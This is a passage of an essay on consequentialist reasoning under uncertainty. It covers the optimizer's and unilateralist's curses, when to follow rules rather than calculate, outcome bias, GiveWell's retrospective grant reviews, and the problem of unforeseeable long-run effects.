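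Ben-Haim's own proposal replaces the prior with a minimum acceptable result, which the officer has to choose and justify. She then asks how wrong each estimate could be before the project fell short of that minimum. If she needs at least 200 households, the borehole can tolerate an error of 500, or 1.67 times its σ, and the repairs can tolerate an error of 200, or twice their σ, so she should choose the repairs. But if she needs 300, the borehole is safer, because it can tolerate an error of 1.33 times its σ, while the repairs can tolerate an error of only one σ.

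### The unilateralist's curse

Several people judging one act run into much the same trouble as one person judging several. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which any member can take a step that affects everybody. All the members want what is best for everyone, and each acts on his own judgment. Suppose the step is harmful and each of N members has an independent probability p of wrongly judging it good. The probability that somebody takes it is

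1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If any one of five members can act alone, and each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a harmful act as beneficial, the chance that at least one of them does it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The group can do harm even when the average of its members' opinions is excellent, because the most optimistic member decides what happens.

In 1859 many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. Thomas Austin, a wealthy grazier, reportedly thought they could do little harm and imported a dozen or two. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

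The formula assumes that errors are independent. Five officials who all trust the same faulty report will tend to make the same mistake, and the chance that someone acts will be closer to 10%. Independent judgment makes a group's average opinion more accurate, but it also makes it more likely that at least one member will be wrong enough to act by mistake.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which members of a group become less willing to act alone, by enough to offset the unilateralist's curse. Members might pool their information before acting. If they can't, each could set a higher threshold for acting, because a member who is alone in favour has probably overestimated the action's value. In their model, the true values of possible actions have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, and the errors in members' estimates have the same standard deviation.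 Each member of a group of two should then act only if he estimates the action's value to be at least 0.54. With four members, the threshold rises to 1.

Members who cannot do these calculations can agree to follow a rule, such as majority vote. Even a rule that the tallest member decides would remove the group's bias toward action. A member who is overruled can still think the others are wrong, as long as he doesn't act on that belief. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they agreed to stop recombinant DNA research until they had discussed its safety together. The Asilomar Conference produced guidelines the following February.

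Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their principle. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, and most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, emphasises this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of lone dissidents better than their failures. They add that the curse may have done some good by offsetting excessive deference to authority. Ellsberg's case fits this second reply, since anyone who leaked the papers risked prison, and fear probably silenced some people who agreed with him. A group should therefore ask, before applying the principle, whether its members are more inclined to act rashly or to hold back.

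### Double or nothing

Someone who knows the exact probabilities can still ruin himself by maximizing expected value. In a game that doubles the player's stake with a probability of 51% and otherwise takes all of it, one round is worth 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 times the stake, so someone who maximizes expected value will play. The same calculation applies after each win, so he will play again. Ten rounds have an expected value of 1.02¹⁰, or 1.22 times the original stake, but the probability of ending with anything is 0.51¹⁰, or 0.12%. The whole expected value comes from that one case in 840, in which he ends with 1,024 times his original stake.

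In January 2022, the economist Tyler Cowen put this game to Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, with the Earth as the stake (*Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, Conversations with Tyler, 2022). Bankman-Fried had just said he felt strongly that a follower of Bentham should be neutral about risks to social welfare. He accepted the game with one main reservation, that the second Earth should be in a separate universe, since people from the first might otherwise have settled it anyway. Cowen suggested that someone who kept playing would end with nothing, and Bankman-Fried answered that such a player might instead end with something enormously valuable.

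FTX collapsed that November, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (Cowen, 2024) reproduces a courtroom report in which Judge Lewis Kaplan describes Bankman-Fried as "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth". According to the report, Kaplan also said Bankman-Fried knew his trading firm was spending customers' money on risky investments, political contributions and property in the Bahamas. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization that had presented Bankman-Fried as a positive example, withdrew its endorsement within days of the collapse.

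People disagree about whether the fraud counts against consequentialism. Critics see taking the deposits as the coin flip put into practice, because if only the expected total matters, the fact that the money belonged to someone else is not in itself an objection. Defenders answer that a competent calculation would have ruled the fraud out, since the harm to customers and to every cause Bankman-Fried supported was foreseeable. This answer defends the standard of rightness better than it defends calculation as a way of deciding, since an ambitious person can easily calculate badly. But Bankman-Fried may not have made such a calculation at all. What he said to Cowen doesn't establish why he took the money, and many people steal without any theory of social welfare.

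A consequentialist can also decline the game. Ordinary gamblers have a reason to stop, because a second million dollars does less for them than the first. Someone who simply adds up well-being lacks this reason, because a second billion happy lives count for as much as the first. He could stop ranking gambles by expected value and put extra weight on avoiding the worst outcomes, but he would then have to say how much extra weight.

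He also has a more practical reason. If the true probability of winning is 49% rather than 51%, ten rounds have an expected value of only 0.82 times the stake. Hardly anyone knows the odds of a real venture to within two percentage points, and the optimizer's curse suggests that people who seek out the most attractive gambles tend to overrate them. A player who loses everything also can't use what he has learned, because he has nothing left to stake.

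### When the error favours the agent

Shrinkage and higher bars deal with random errors. Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, points out that people also err in their own favour. When an act would benefit us, we are apt to underestimate how much it would harm others and how likely that harm is. As evidence, Hooker observes in *Right, Wrong, and Rule-consequentialism* that most people think the political party that would benefit them most would also be best for the country, though only some of them can be right.

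In his essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky uses this kind of error to argue for firm rules. He accepts that consequences are what matter, but thinks human brains are "corrupted hardware" for judging them. Our ancestors gained by seizing power and by sincerely believing they did it for the good of the tribe. So when a person feels sure that everyone would be better off if he cheated his way into power, the feeling is poor evidence that they would be. He will do better by his own standard if he simply refuses to cheat.

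A fairly good judge of consequences can still do better to distrust himself whenever he concludes that he should break a rule, if breaking it is rarely for the best. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man could break a rule in a thousand situations, and that doing so would be for the best in ten. He recognizes nine of those. In the other 990, he wrongly concludes that he should break the rule one time in ten, which makes 99 mistakes. He is therefore convinced 108 times that he should break the rule, and he is right nine times, or one in twelve.

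These numbers do not support an absolute rule. If a justified exception did more than eleven times as much good as an unjustified one did harm, he should break the rule whenever he felt convinced. Yudkowsky's argument applies to the estimate of this ratio too, since a man who wants to break a rule will also be inclined to exaggerate the stakes.

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), R. M. Hare tried to say when people should trust their own calculations of consequences. He describes two imaginary extremes. The "archangel" has superhuman knowledge and no biases, and can work out the best act in any situation. The "prole" cannot do this at all and must rely on sound, simple principles he has learned by heart. Real people are somewhere in between. Hare wants them to live mostly by such principles, which he calls the intuitive level of moral thinking. He wants them to move to the critical level, where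 they reason about consequences, when two principles conflict or a case is highly unusual.

The philosopher David McNaughton objected that nobody can keep the two levels separate by thinking like a utilitarian while acting on principles that aren't utilitarian. Hare had already answered this kind of objection by saying that he did his own moral thinking this way. That answers the charge that it is impossible, but leaves open how well he did it. Yudkowsky's argument raises a harder problem for Hare, because someone who badly wants to break a promise will easily convince himself that his situation is highly unusual.

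Jan Kulveit, another writer on LessWrong, gives a different reason for keeping to rules and virtues. He calls deontology and virtue ethics "effective theories", a term from physics for theories that work at one scale without tracking the details at smaller scales. An engineer can use the temperature and pressure of a gas without following its molecules. Likewise, people who can't trace every consequence of their actions can still act on honesty and loyalty.

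Kulveit also thinks, as a guess about how minds work, that an act changes the person who does it. Someone who steals a little may come to believe that the owner wouldn't have minded, or that everyone steals, and will find it easier to steal again. If so, a clever person cannot protect himself by calculating first and then correcting for bias, because he will later calculate with altered beliefs and wants. This would explain why small dishonesties might do more harm than someone counting only the money taken would expect.

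### Trusting people who calculate

Self-serving error also affects people who don't make it. Hooker asks us to imagine a society in which everyone knows that others will break a promise or steal whenever they are convinced that doing so has the highest expected value, and that bias distorts such calculations. People would have to do a great deal to protect themselves and would rarely risk cooperating on anything that took time. Hooker thinks this need for assurance about how others will behave is enough reason to reject calculation as an everyday method, even without the problems of ignorance and the effort of working everything out.

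Everett, Pizarro and Crockett tested part of this idea in *Inference of Trustworthiness from Intuitive Moral Judgments* (2016). Participants learned how other people had responded to moral dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five. Across five studies, participants saw people who rejected such sacrifices as more trustworthy, preferred them as partners, and trusted them more in economic games played for money.

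These results only partly support Hooker. The participants may have disliked the willingness to kill more than the calculating, and they might not be put off at all by someone who calculates how to divide a charity budget. People can also be wrong about who deserves their trust.

### Rules also err

Someone too biased to judge a single case may also be too biased to write a good rule. Respectable people in slave states thought it their duty to return runaway slaves to their owners, and the people who taught that duty profited from it. A person who followed the rule did more harm than one who made exceptions.

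Rules also go out of date or make people miss opportunities. The officer who drills only where a neighbouring village has struck water will hit fewer dry holes. But some villages with no such neighbour may have plenty of water, and she will never find out, because her rule keeps her from drilling there.

Even so, a person may judge better when making a rule than when deciding whether to break it. A treasurer who adopts a rule against borrowing from club funds does so before he has debts to pay. Later he will know more about his circumstances, but he will also want the money. Whether new information matters more than protection from temptation depends on the decision. It does when a doctor has to adapt a treatment to an unexpected reaction, but the treasurer probably needs the protection more.

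Rules such as "keep your promises" also have the advantage that many people have tried them in many situations. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since a rule can last because it keeps a society stable or suits its rulers. But the treasurer has even less evidence for his new theory that borrowing is harmless this time.

Someone therefore has to consider consequences to decide when a rule should change. Self-serving error should do less damage if people revise rules between cases, as sports leagues do between seasons, and give a say to those who stand to lose. The treasurer can propose at the annual meeting that officers be allowed to borrow from club funds. If he is embarrassed to propose it, that suggests his reasons may be self-serving. This advice fails when the people who control the rules are the problem, as Ellsberg believed they were.

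### Hooker's rule-consequentialism

Hare uses rules to guide decisions, but he judges whether an act is right by its consequences. A person who breaks a promise has done the right thing if breaking it does the most good, even if he decided unwisely. Hooker, a rule consequentialist, thinks the rules also determine what is right, and he judges a code by what would happen if people in general internalized it. Breaking a promise can therefore be wrong even when it does somewhat more good than keeping it. When tempted to break a rule, a follower of Hooker can often just follow it, without having to wonder, as a follower of Hare always must, whether this case is the exception.

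Because people have to internalize the code, the effort and harm involved in teaching it count against it. Children start out self-interested, so getting them to care as much about strangers as about their own families would take enormous effort, even if a code requiring complete impartiality might otherwise seem best. Hooker suspects that the teaching could succeed only by weakening children's attachment to their families, leaving people who cared only weakly about anything.

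Hooker considers two arguments for rule-consequentialism. The first is that the point of morality is to produce good consequences, and that people would produce the best consequences if they accepted rule-consequentialism. He admits that many people reject the first premise and that the second remains unsettled. He also admits that a theory might be the best one to accept without being correct, as Railton said of Kantianism in the world of the punishing demon.

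The second argument starts from people's firmest moral convictions. We are more confident that torturing people for fun is wrong than we are of any theory, so a theory should agree with such convictions and explain them. Hooker thinks his theory does this better than its consequentialist rivals. An aspiring consequentialist who hoped to check moral convictions against outcomes may find this unhelpful, because Hooker uses those convictions to test theories.

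Hooker's theory still requires judgment. In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), he includes a rule that people must prevent disasters, even if that means breaking other rules. Without it, his theory would require someone to keep a trivial promise even when breaking it would save a city from fire. But people who want to break a rule can persuade themselves that a disaster is coming, much as they can that a case is highly unusual. The exception does less damage if "disaster" covers only harms that anyone would recognize.

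Choosing a code also means forecasting what would happen if most people lived by it, and nobody can test that on a whole society. A reformer who compares many codes and picks the most promising is vulnerable to the optimizer's curse. Estimates for untried codes will be the noisiest, so the reformer should shrink them the most toward what reforms of that kind have usually achieved. Hooker's theory also leans mildly against untried codes, because he breaks ties in favour of the code closest to conventional morality. A reformer worried about the curse might go further and change one rule at a time, starting somewhere small enough that the old rule could be restored.

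## What an agent can learn from results

A reformer who tries a new rule in one place, and could still restore the old one, has to decide whether the new rule did better. The outcome alone can't settle this, because it also depends on luck and on what would have happened anyway. A reformer who keeps every rule that was followed by a good outcome will often keep rules that didn't cause it.

### Checking a forecast

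In an invented case, the aid officer pays for pipe repairs in a small town. Before the work starts, she writes down her prediction that 400 households will have clean water afterwards. She expects that 50 of them would have got it anyway, so the repairs will make a difference to 350. A year later she counts 420, which is 20 more than she predicted. But nearby towns with the same old pipes and no repairs have improved too, because the provincial government has been extending its network. Judging by those towns, she estimates that 170 of the 420 households would have had clean water without the repairs.

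| Households | Forecast | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| With clean water | 400 | 420 |
| Would have had it anyway | 50 | 170 |
| Difference made by the repairs | 350 | 250 |

The repairs did less good than she expected, and the table helps explain why. The plumbers reached 20 more households than she forecast, while her guess about what would happen without the repairs was wrong by 120. She has no reason to change plumbers, but before she pays for anything in the next town, she should ask what the government is planning there. If she had counted only the households reached, she would have concluded that her forecast was slightly cautious and made the same mistake again.

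Writing the forecast down matters because memory is unreliable. Fischhoff and Beyth (1975), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students to estimate the chances of possible results of President Nixon's visits to Beijing and Moscow, and later asked them to recall their estimates. The students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The officer also needs to record the parts of her forecast. If she had written down only 350, she would know she had been wrong but not which guess to correct.

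The counterfactual is the hardest part, because nobody can observe it. The nearby towns are a stand-in for what would have happened in hers, and they may be a poor one. The government may have had money for them only because she was paying for repairs it would otherwise have made in her town. In that case, 250 overestimates the difference she made in her own town, and some of the good she did is in the nearby towns, where she has not counted it.

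With many recorded forecasts, an agent can also check its probabilities. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 35% of the events they give a 35% chance will happen. In 2018 GiveWell, an American organization that looks for the charities that do the most good per dollar, made a grant to Fortify Health, which helps Indian flour mills add iron to their flour. On the grant's page, *Fortify Health — General Support*, GiveWell staff put the chance of another grant for this work by May 2019 at 35%. The next grant came in August 2019, according to GiveWell's *Fortify Health*, a page about a later grant. That the grant came after the deadline is hardly a reason to think 35% was wrong.

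### How much one result proves

Suppose a driller offers the officer a new method for choosing where to drill. If the method is good, 70% of the wells will strike water. If it is useless, 50% will, because half of all wells in the district do. She begins by thinking these two possibilities equally likely. Bayes' rule tells her how to revise that opinion:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result if the method is good ÷ probability of the result if it is useless)

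Her odds start at 1, meaning one to one. Each wet well multiplies them by 0.7 ÷ 0.5 = 1.4, and each dry well multiplies them by 0.3 ÷ 0.5 = 0.6.

| Result | Odds that the method is good | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One wet well | 1.4 | 58% |
| One dry well | 0.6 | 37.5% |
| 7 wet wells in 10 | 1.4⁷ × 0.6³ ≈ 2.28 | 69% |
| 70 wet wells in 100 | 1.4⁷⁰ × 0.6³⁰ ≈ 3,700 | over 99.9% |

A good method of choosing where to drill should find water in seven wells out of ten. But if an agent drills ten wells and seven are wet, there is still almost one chance in three that her method is useless, because a useless method would do at least that well by luck about 17% of the time. If she gave up on any method whose first well was dry, she would reject 30% of the good ones.

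The calculation treats each well as a separate trial. If she drills a hundred wells into the same layer of rock, they may all be wet or all be dry, and she will have learned little more than she would from one. The calculation also depends on her knowing how often wells would strike water without the method, which it takes to be half the time. In a district where 70% of wells strike water wherever people drill, seventy wet wells in a hundred would be no evidence for the method.

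Few people get to make the same important choice a hundred times. Juan, the devoted husband in Railton's example, won't have a hundred marriages to test whether his devotion does more good than a cooler character would. People in his position can learn from others. A hundred officers who drill one well each and pool their records have as much evidence as one officer who drills a hundred, as long as they also report the dry wells.

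### Outcome bias

Most people draw stronger conclusions from a single result than this arithmetic allows. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked undergraduates to rate the thinking behind other people's decisions. In one case, a doctor decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his chest pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the decision higher when told that the operation had succeeded than when told that the man had died.

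The effect appeared across five experiments, which also covered gambles for money. In the gambles, the students rated a choice higher when it paid off, and also when the rejected option turned out badly. Those who were asked generally said outcomes should not affect their ratings, but the outcomes did.

Aiyer and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 Americans recruited online, each of whom read about only one outcome. They found a larger effect than the original study did, even among participants who said outcomes should not count.

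Someone who doesn't know what a doctor knew can reasonably judge him partly by what happened to his patient, since a death may be a sign that he overlooked something. Baron and Hershey removed this reason by making clear that the students had all the information available to the doctor. A relative who hears only that the patient died has this reason, although one death in an operation that kills 8% of patients should not change her opinion of the doctor much.

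### Where experience teaches

Some people clearly learn from experience, even though single results are so uninformative. The psychologist Robin Hogarth, in *Educating Intuition* (2001), attributes the difference between those who learn and those who don't to their learning environments. In a "kind" environment, people get accurate and plentiful feedback on their judgments, while in a "wicked" one the feedback is missing or misleading.

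Hogarth's best-known example of a wicked environment is a physician in early twentieth-century New York who was admired for diagnosing typhoid before the symptoms were clear. He went from bed to bed feeling patients' tongues, and again and again the patients he picked out developed typhoid. He was probably infecting them with his unwashed hands. Every correct diagnosis made him more confident, and he had no way to see how those patients would have done if he had stayed away.

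Daniel Kahneman had studied errors of judgment, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other experienced people who made good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that such intuitions can be trusted under two conditions. The surroundings must be regular enough that what a person can notice now is a reliable sign of what will happen next, and the person must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, but people who pick stocks or forecast politics years ahead do not, because their surroundings are too irregular.

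Regular surroundings can still involve luck. A good poker player loses many hands, but better play wins more often over an evening, so players can learn from their results. Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide, since a stock picker can feel as sure of his intuitions as a firefighter does.

Donors who help strangers abroad are usually in a wicked environment for learning. They rarely see the results, which may take years to appear, and they can't learn from a charity's grateful letter what would have happened without their money. Unless someone investigates, they could give for decades without getting better at it.

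### GiveWell's reviews of past grants

In July 2025 GiveWell published its first "lookbacks", reviews of grants typically made two or three years earlier. As GiveWell's *What We've Learned from Our First Lookbacks* explains, staff talk to the charity and to outsiders, go through data from the programme and update their research. They then re-estimate the grant's cost-effectiveness and compare the result with their original estimate. GiveWell states these estimates as multiples of the good it thinks the same money would do if given as cash to poor households. When it made these grants, it usually funded programmes that it estimated at eight times that benchmark or higher.

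The staff have to estimate how many lives a programme saved, because nobody can identify a child who would have died without a particular vaccine or vitamin capsule. They estimate how many extra children the programme reached, and combine that with evidence from elsewhere about how much the treatment reduces deaths. When they say that a grant did better or worse than forecast, they are comparing two estimates.

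**Vitamin A in Nigeria.** In 2021 GiveWell gave $7.5 million to Helen Keller Intl, a charity that supports government campaigns to give young children vitamin A, to help it expand into new Nigerian states. Over the first two years, almost everything countable went to plan. In its full review, GiveWell estimates that the charity delivered about 11 million supplements, as expected, and spent $5.5 million, against an expected $5 million. Yet GiveWell lowered its estimate of the deaths averted from 2,200 to 450. It had estimated that the programme, across Nigeria as a whole, was 24 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, and it lowered that to between 2 and 11 times, depending on the state.

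In 2021 GiveWell estimated that 25% of children in Nigeria lacked vitamin A, but it lowered this to 14% after a newer national survey. That change alone reduces the programme's estimated cost-effectiveness by about 45%. GiveWell had also roughly guessed that, in every country where Helen Keller worked, only 5% of children would get the supplements without the charity's help. It now thinks the figure is about 45% in these states, so the charity can take credit for 55 out of every hundred children who receive supplements, instead of 95.

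Both corrections came from better information about Nigeria, not from watching how the grant turned out, and GiveWell could have looked for some of that information earlier. The reviewers regret not paying for a survey in at least three states before the campaigns began. GiveWell had also registered no forecasts for the grant, so the reviewers had to reconstruct their expectations from an old model. They remain very unsure of the new estimate because two measures of vitamin A deficiency in the survey conflict.

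GiveWell had already acted on some of its doubts. In 2022 it made its first estimates for individual states, and two, Akwa Ibom and Ekiti, fell below its threshold. Helen Keller stopped working in both within about a year of arriving. Helen Keller reported that the state governments were unhappy and that coverage soon dropped from over 80% to around 60%, though GiveWell has not verified this. Later estimates also put both states below the threshold, so leaving may have been right, but leaving so quickly probably did some harm. An agent that changes course whenever its estimates change will do this kind of harm many times, sometimes for changes it later regrets.

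GiveWell now estimates cost-effectiveness state by state before funding this work in Nigeria, and it publishes forecasts with all its grants. It also plans to rely less on its models when deciding whether to leave a place, and to consider giving charities more time to withdraw. In December 2024 it renewed support for Adamawa and Taraba, the two states from the original grant that met its threshold, and added Niger State, according to GiveWell's *Helen Keller Intl — Vitamin A Supplementation (December 2024)*. GiveWell estimates that its latest vitamin A grant to the charity is 25 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, which it attributes to choosing locations more precisely. Its reviewers recognized that picking the states with the highest estimates risks the optimizer's curse, because the highest estimates are more likely to be too high. They plan to check state figures against the views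 of health ministries and the charity.

GiveWell now thinks its grant to Fortify Health, which works with mills to add iron to flour in India, was about twice as cost-effective as it had projected. It recommended the $8.2 million grant in December 2021, mostly to bring in more mills. It estimated that the work with mills would be about five times as cost-effective as its benchmark over the first three years, and allowed a 40% chance that Fortify Health would take twice as long as planned to reach its targets. Instead, the number of mills grew from 7 to 125 in three years, and the cost of reaching each person was about half the original estimate, according to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 30*.

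In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Fortify Health says it spent 69% of its budget and reached 28% more people than projected, which works out at roughly half the expected cost per person. It credits most of this to better management. It concentrated on clusters of mills, negotiated cheaper supplies, and cut the time needed to get a mill started from eleven months to three.

The post also says that changes to GiveWell's model raised the estimate. GiveWell now counted benefits it had omitted in 2021, such as fewer deaths among newborns. A survey had also found that people ate less of the flour than GiveWell had assumed, 132 grams a day instead of 191. The same amount of flour therefore counts as reaching 45% more people, each of whom gets less iron. If the original projection used the higher figure, this correction alone could explain why Fortify Health reached more people than projected.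 That would fit its admission that it missed its production targets for two years. The correction does not affect how much money Fortify Health saved.

The grant also paid for an attempt to get fortified flour into government programmes, which went badly. For three years Fortify Health tried to persuade senior officials, who were often transferred before they could sign anything. In Maharashtra, a relationship it had built since 2019 ended in a refusal in 2024. Hogarth's distinction helps explain why Fortify Health improved so much faster with mills. It could start one mill after another, see within months how each was doing, and adjust. Negotiations with governments were few and slow, and a transfer could end one that was going well, so Fortify Health could learn little about its strategy from a failure. In late 2025 it switched to starting with smaller programmes run by local bodies.

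GiveWell renewed its support with a two-year grant of $10 million. The review gave it good reason to believe that Fortify Health can supply iron cheaply, but less reason to be sure how much the iron helps. GiveWell staff also looked for flaws in their own case, and *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Iron Grantmaking* mentions recent analyses that suggest smaller effects. GiveWell is paying for a trial in Bangladesh that will measure whether extra iron reduces fatigue.

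**Luck and bad data.** A third review covered $17 million for New Incentives, which pays small sums to caregivers in northern Nigeria who bring children for vaccination. GiveWell raised its estimate of the deaths averted from 4,300 to 7,900 because enrolling a child had cost about $20 instead of $40. It thinks the likely reasons are the programme's growing size, the charity's efforts to save money, and a fall in the value of the Nigerian currency. In 2025 it had not yet determined how much each contributed. The breakdown matters for GiveWell's next forecast because other growing charities may also become cheaper to run, but it can't count on another devaluation.

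An agent that checks its forecasts also needs to look for mistakes in those checks. GiveWell first announced that its total of $120 million in funding for New Incentives had averted or would avert about 27,000 deaths. Twelve days later it found an error in the review, and after rechecking its work it raised the figure to about 45,000.

Sometimes the observations are wrong. In 2022 GiveWell granted around $65 million to a programme that installs chlorine dispensers where people collect water. The programme's own monitoring looked good until a separate study in Kenya found far less chlorine in use. After independent surveys, GiveWell concluded that only about a third as many people were using the dispensers as it had estimated. In GiveWell's webinar *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026), the programme director Julie Faller said that most of the discrepancy probably arose because the data collectors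 had departed from the written procedure, for instance in choosing which households to visit. According to its written recap, GiveWell decided not to renew the funding.

In Tanzania, the difficulty was working out what would have happened without the programme. GiveWell had paid for advisers to help the government supply amoxicillin, which treats pneumonia in children, and the share of health facilities stocking it rose from about 48% to 90%. But the government had asked for this help because it already wanted to supply more. Reviewers therefore looked at medicines the advisers had not worked on, such as paracetamol. The availability of these medicines had also risen, but more slowly, which is some evidence that the advisers made a difference. This evidence is not conclusive, because the government might have favoured amoxicillin anyway. After reviewing five programmes of this kind, GiveWell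 (2026) reported that evaluating them had been even harder than it expected, partly because its data sources conflicted.

GiveWell came closest to observing its effect on deaths in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where it funds mosquito nets. The campaigns reached different provinces at different times, so researchers could compare children born shortly before a campaign with those born shortly after. GiveWell reports that the campaigns reduced the risk of death by about a quarter, close to what its model had predicted. Researchers cannot tell from this comparison which children the nets saved, and the result could be misleading if something else that affects children's health changed at the same times. But the comparison tests the model against actual deaths, which none of the other reviews described here did.

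### Guidance and blame

GiveWell's reviewers concluded that, knowing what they know now, they would probably have made a smaller grant in Nigeria, but they did not say that anyone deserved blame for the larger one. *Consequentialism is a compass, not a judge*, a post on LessWrong, defends this separation between guiding choices and assigning blame. In its example, a woman on a crowded bus trips over a seated man's foot and breaks her arm. In one version, the man looks down and laughs evilly. In another, he wakes with a start and apologizes profusely. The post argues that consequentialism is meant to guide choices, so the man can use it to decide to tuck in his feet on the next bus, but it does not measure how bad a person he is. This is the post's answer to people who reject consequentialism because they think it must condemn both men equally for the same harm.

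The post allows that harm can be evidence of bad character. If nine out of ten people who tripped women did it on purpose, a broken arm would be good reason for suspicion. The post also recommends treating one's past self as generously as one treats other people and, after a mistake, looking for what can still be put right instead of blaming oneself endlessly.

Consequentialists should sometimes assess what people have done, because an agent cannot correct itself without deciding that some of its past choices were worse than the alternatives. They can also blame people when it does some good. For example, they can scold a reckless driver who has not yet hit anyone if that would make him slow down.

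A commenter on the post thinks that motives can mislead in the other direction. The post imagines Bob, who embezzles money to build an orphanage, and its author would rather spend time with him than with an ordinary embezzler. The commenter considers Bob more dangerous than a man with limited ambitions who steals to pay for parties, because someone who breaks rules for the good of the world may go on to break more important ones. The author replies that Bob was supposed to be kind and stupid, and agrees that both embezzlers must be stopped, which they can accept without settling who is the worse person.

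Blaming people for bad outcomes can also make their decisions worse. The aid officer once had to choose between a borehole that would supply 400 households on average and filters that would certainly supply 300. If her superiors reprimand anyone who drills a dry hole, she will learn to buy filters, and each time she does, 100 fewer households will get water on average. She will also have a reason to hide her dry holes, which would keep other officers from learning from them.

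But a careless officer can blame every dry hole on bad luck if her superiors ignore results altogether. They would do better to compare her results with her written forecasts. If about 80% of the holes she rated 80% likely to strike water do so, the dry ones are no sign of a fault. If her estimates were right and the holes independent, ten such holes in a row would all be dry only about once in ten million times. After a run like that, someone else should choose the sites. Her superiors can make that change without deciding whether she was careless or badly taught.

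## Consequences that are never observed

The officer's superiors can compare her forecasts with the number of households that get water, but that number covers only a small part of her wells' effects. A girl who no longer spends her mornings fetching water may stay at school longer, marry later and have fewer children. Families may move in from drier villages. The officer will hear about almost none of this. Some of it will happen after she retires, and some will affect thousands of people in other districts too slightly for anyone to notice. Her wells will also affect which people are born, and nobody can observe the lives of those who would have been born instead. Drilling more wells would average out the luck in the results she sees, but she still wouldn't see the other effects.

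### How small acts change who exists

James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that the effects nobody can foresee far outweigh all the others. He imagines Richard, a bandit in what is now southern Germany around 100 BC, who kills everyone in a village except Angie, a pregnant woman he spares on a whim. Angie turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Lenman's argument runs roughly as follows, with an example for the second step from Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016).

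1. Some acts change who will exist. If Richard had killed Angie, none of her descendants would have been born.
2. Very small acts do this too. Someone who helps an old lady across the road delays other people by a few seconds. If one of them is going to conceive a child that day, a few seconds will almost certainly mean a different sperm, and so a different child.
3. The changes multiply. The different child delays other people in turn and has different children, so the number of changed identities grows with each generation.
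4. Different people do different things, and over the centuries some of those things matter enormously.
5. The foreseeable effects of most acts are therefore a negligible part of the total.
6. If an act is right only when its actual consequences are the best available, people can almost never tell whether they have acted rightly.

Lenman then uses this against consequentialism, as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* explain. When Hitler started the Holocaust, he too changed who would exist, so a consequentialist can't tell whether he acted wrongly. But he obviously did, so Lenman concludes that consequentialism is false.

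G. E. Moore suggested that the effects of an act fade with time, and J. J. C. Smart compared them to ripples on a pond. Such fading is hard to believe in if the number of changed identities keeps growing. In *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, Shiller defends a version of the idea that depends on chance. If someone puts the three of diamonds on top of a deck and then shuffles fairly, that card is no more likely to end up on top than any other. Similarly, if enough of history is a matter of real chance, sparing Angie may have made Hitler's own birth possible without making it much more likely that somebody like him would come to power.

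Shiller measures such influence by adding up the sizes of the changes in the probabilities of the possible outcomes and halving the total. If tossing a coin a certain way makes heads 60% likely instead of 50%, the shift is 0.1. He thinks ordinary acts shift the probability of, say, a genocide in the next century by only a tiny amount, and he gives 10⁻²⁰ as an example of a shift too small to count as massive.

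But a shift of that size could outweigh everything the agent can foresee. *Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) cites a calculation by Nick Bostrom about the risk of human extinction. Bostrom supposes a 1% chance that estimates on which humanity might spread to the stars and run minds on computers are correct. Reducing the risk by 10⁻²⁰ would then be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives.

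### Cancelling out in expectation

The unforeseeable good and bad effects of an act probably don't cancel out. If each effect is equally likely to add or subtract one unit of value, independently of the others, the total after *n* effects will on average be about 0.8√n units from zero, which is 8 units after a hundred effects and 800 after a million. Greaves uses this result to argue that even a good act is only about 50% likely to have better total consequences than its alternative.

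The effects can still cancel in expectation. Take any remote effect E and two acts, A and B. E makes no difference to which act has the higher expected value if

P(E would follow A but not B) = P(E would follow B but not A)

When this symmetry holds for every unforeseeable effect, only the foreseeable effects can give a reason to choose one act over the other. The symmetry seems to hold in the case of the old lady. Helping her might lead to another murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, but so might leaving her at the kerb, and nobody has any reason to think one likelier than the other.

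Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give equal probabilities to possibilities when they have no evidence favouring any of them. The principle can produce contradictory probabilities. Suppose all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour. The probability that it is red is one half if the possibilities are "red" and "not red", but one quarter if they are red, blue, green and yellow.

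Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted principle. Anyone who knows nothing about a coin except that it has two sides should still give heads a probability of 50%, and the statistics behind medical trials usually start from a similar assumption. Nobody has worked out exactly where the principle applies, but she thinks it clearly applies to the case of the old lady. Elinor Mason, in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference* (2004), is less confident that anyone can defend the principle, but argues that all practical reasoning would collapse without it.

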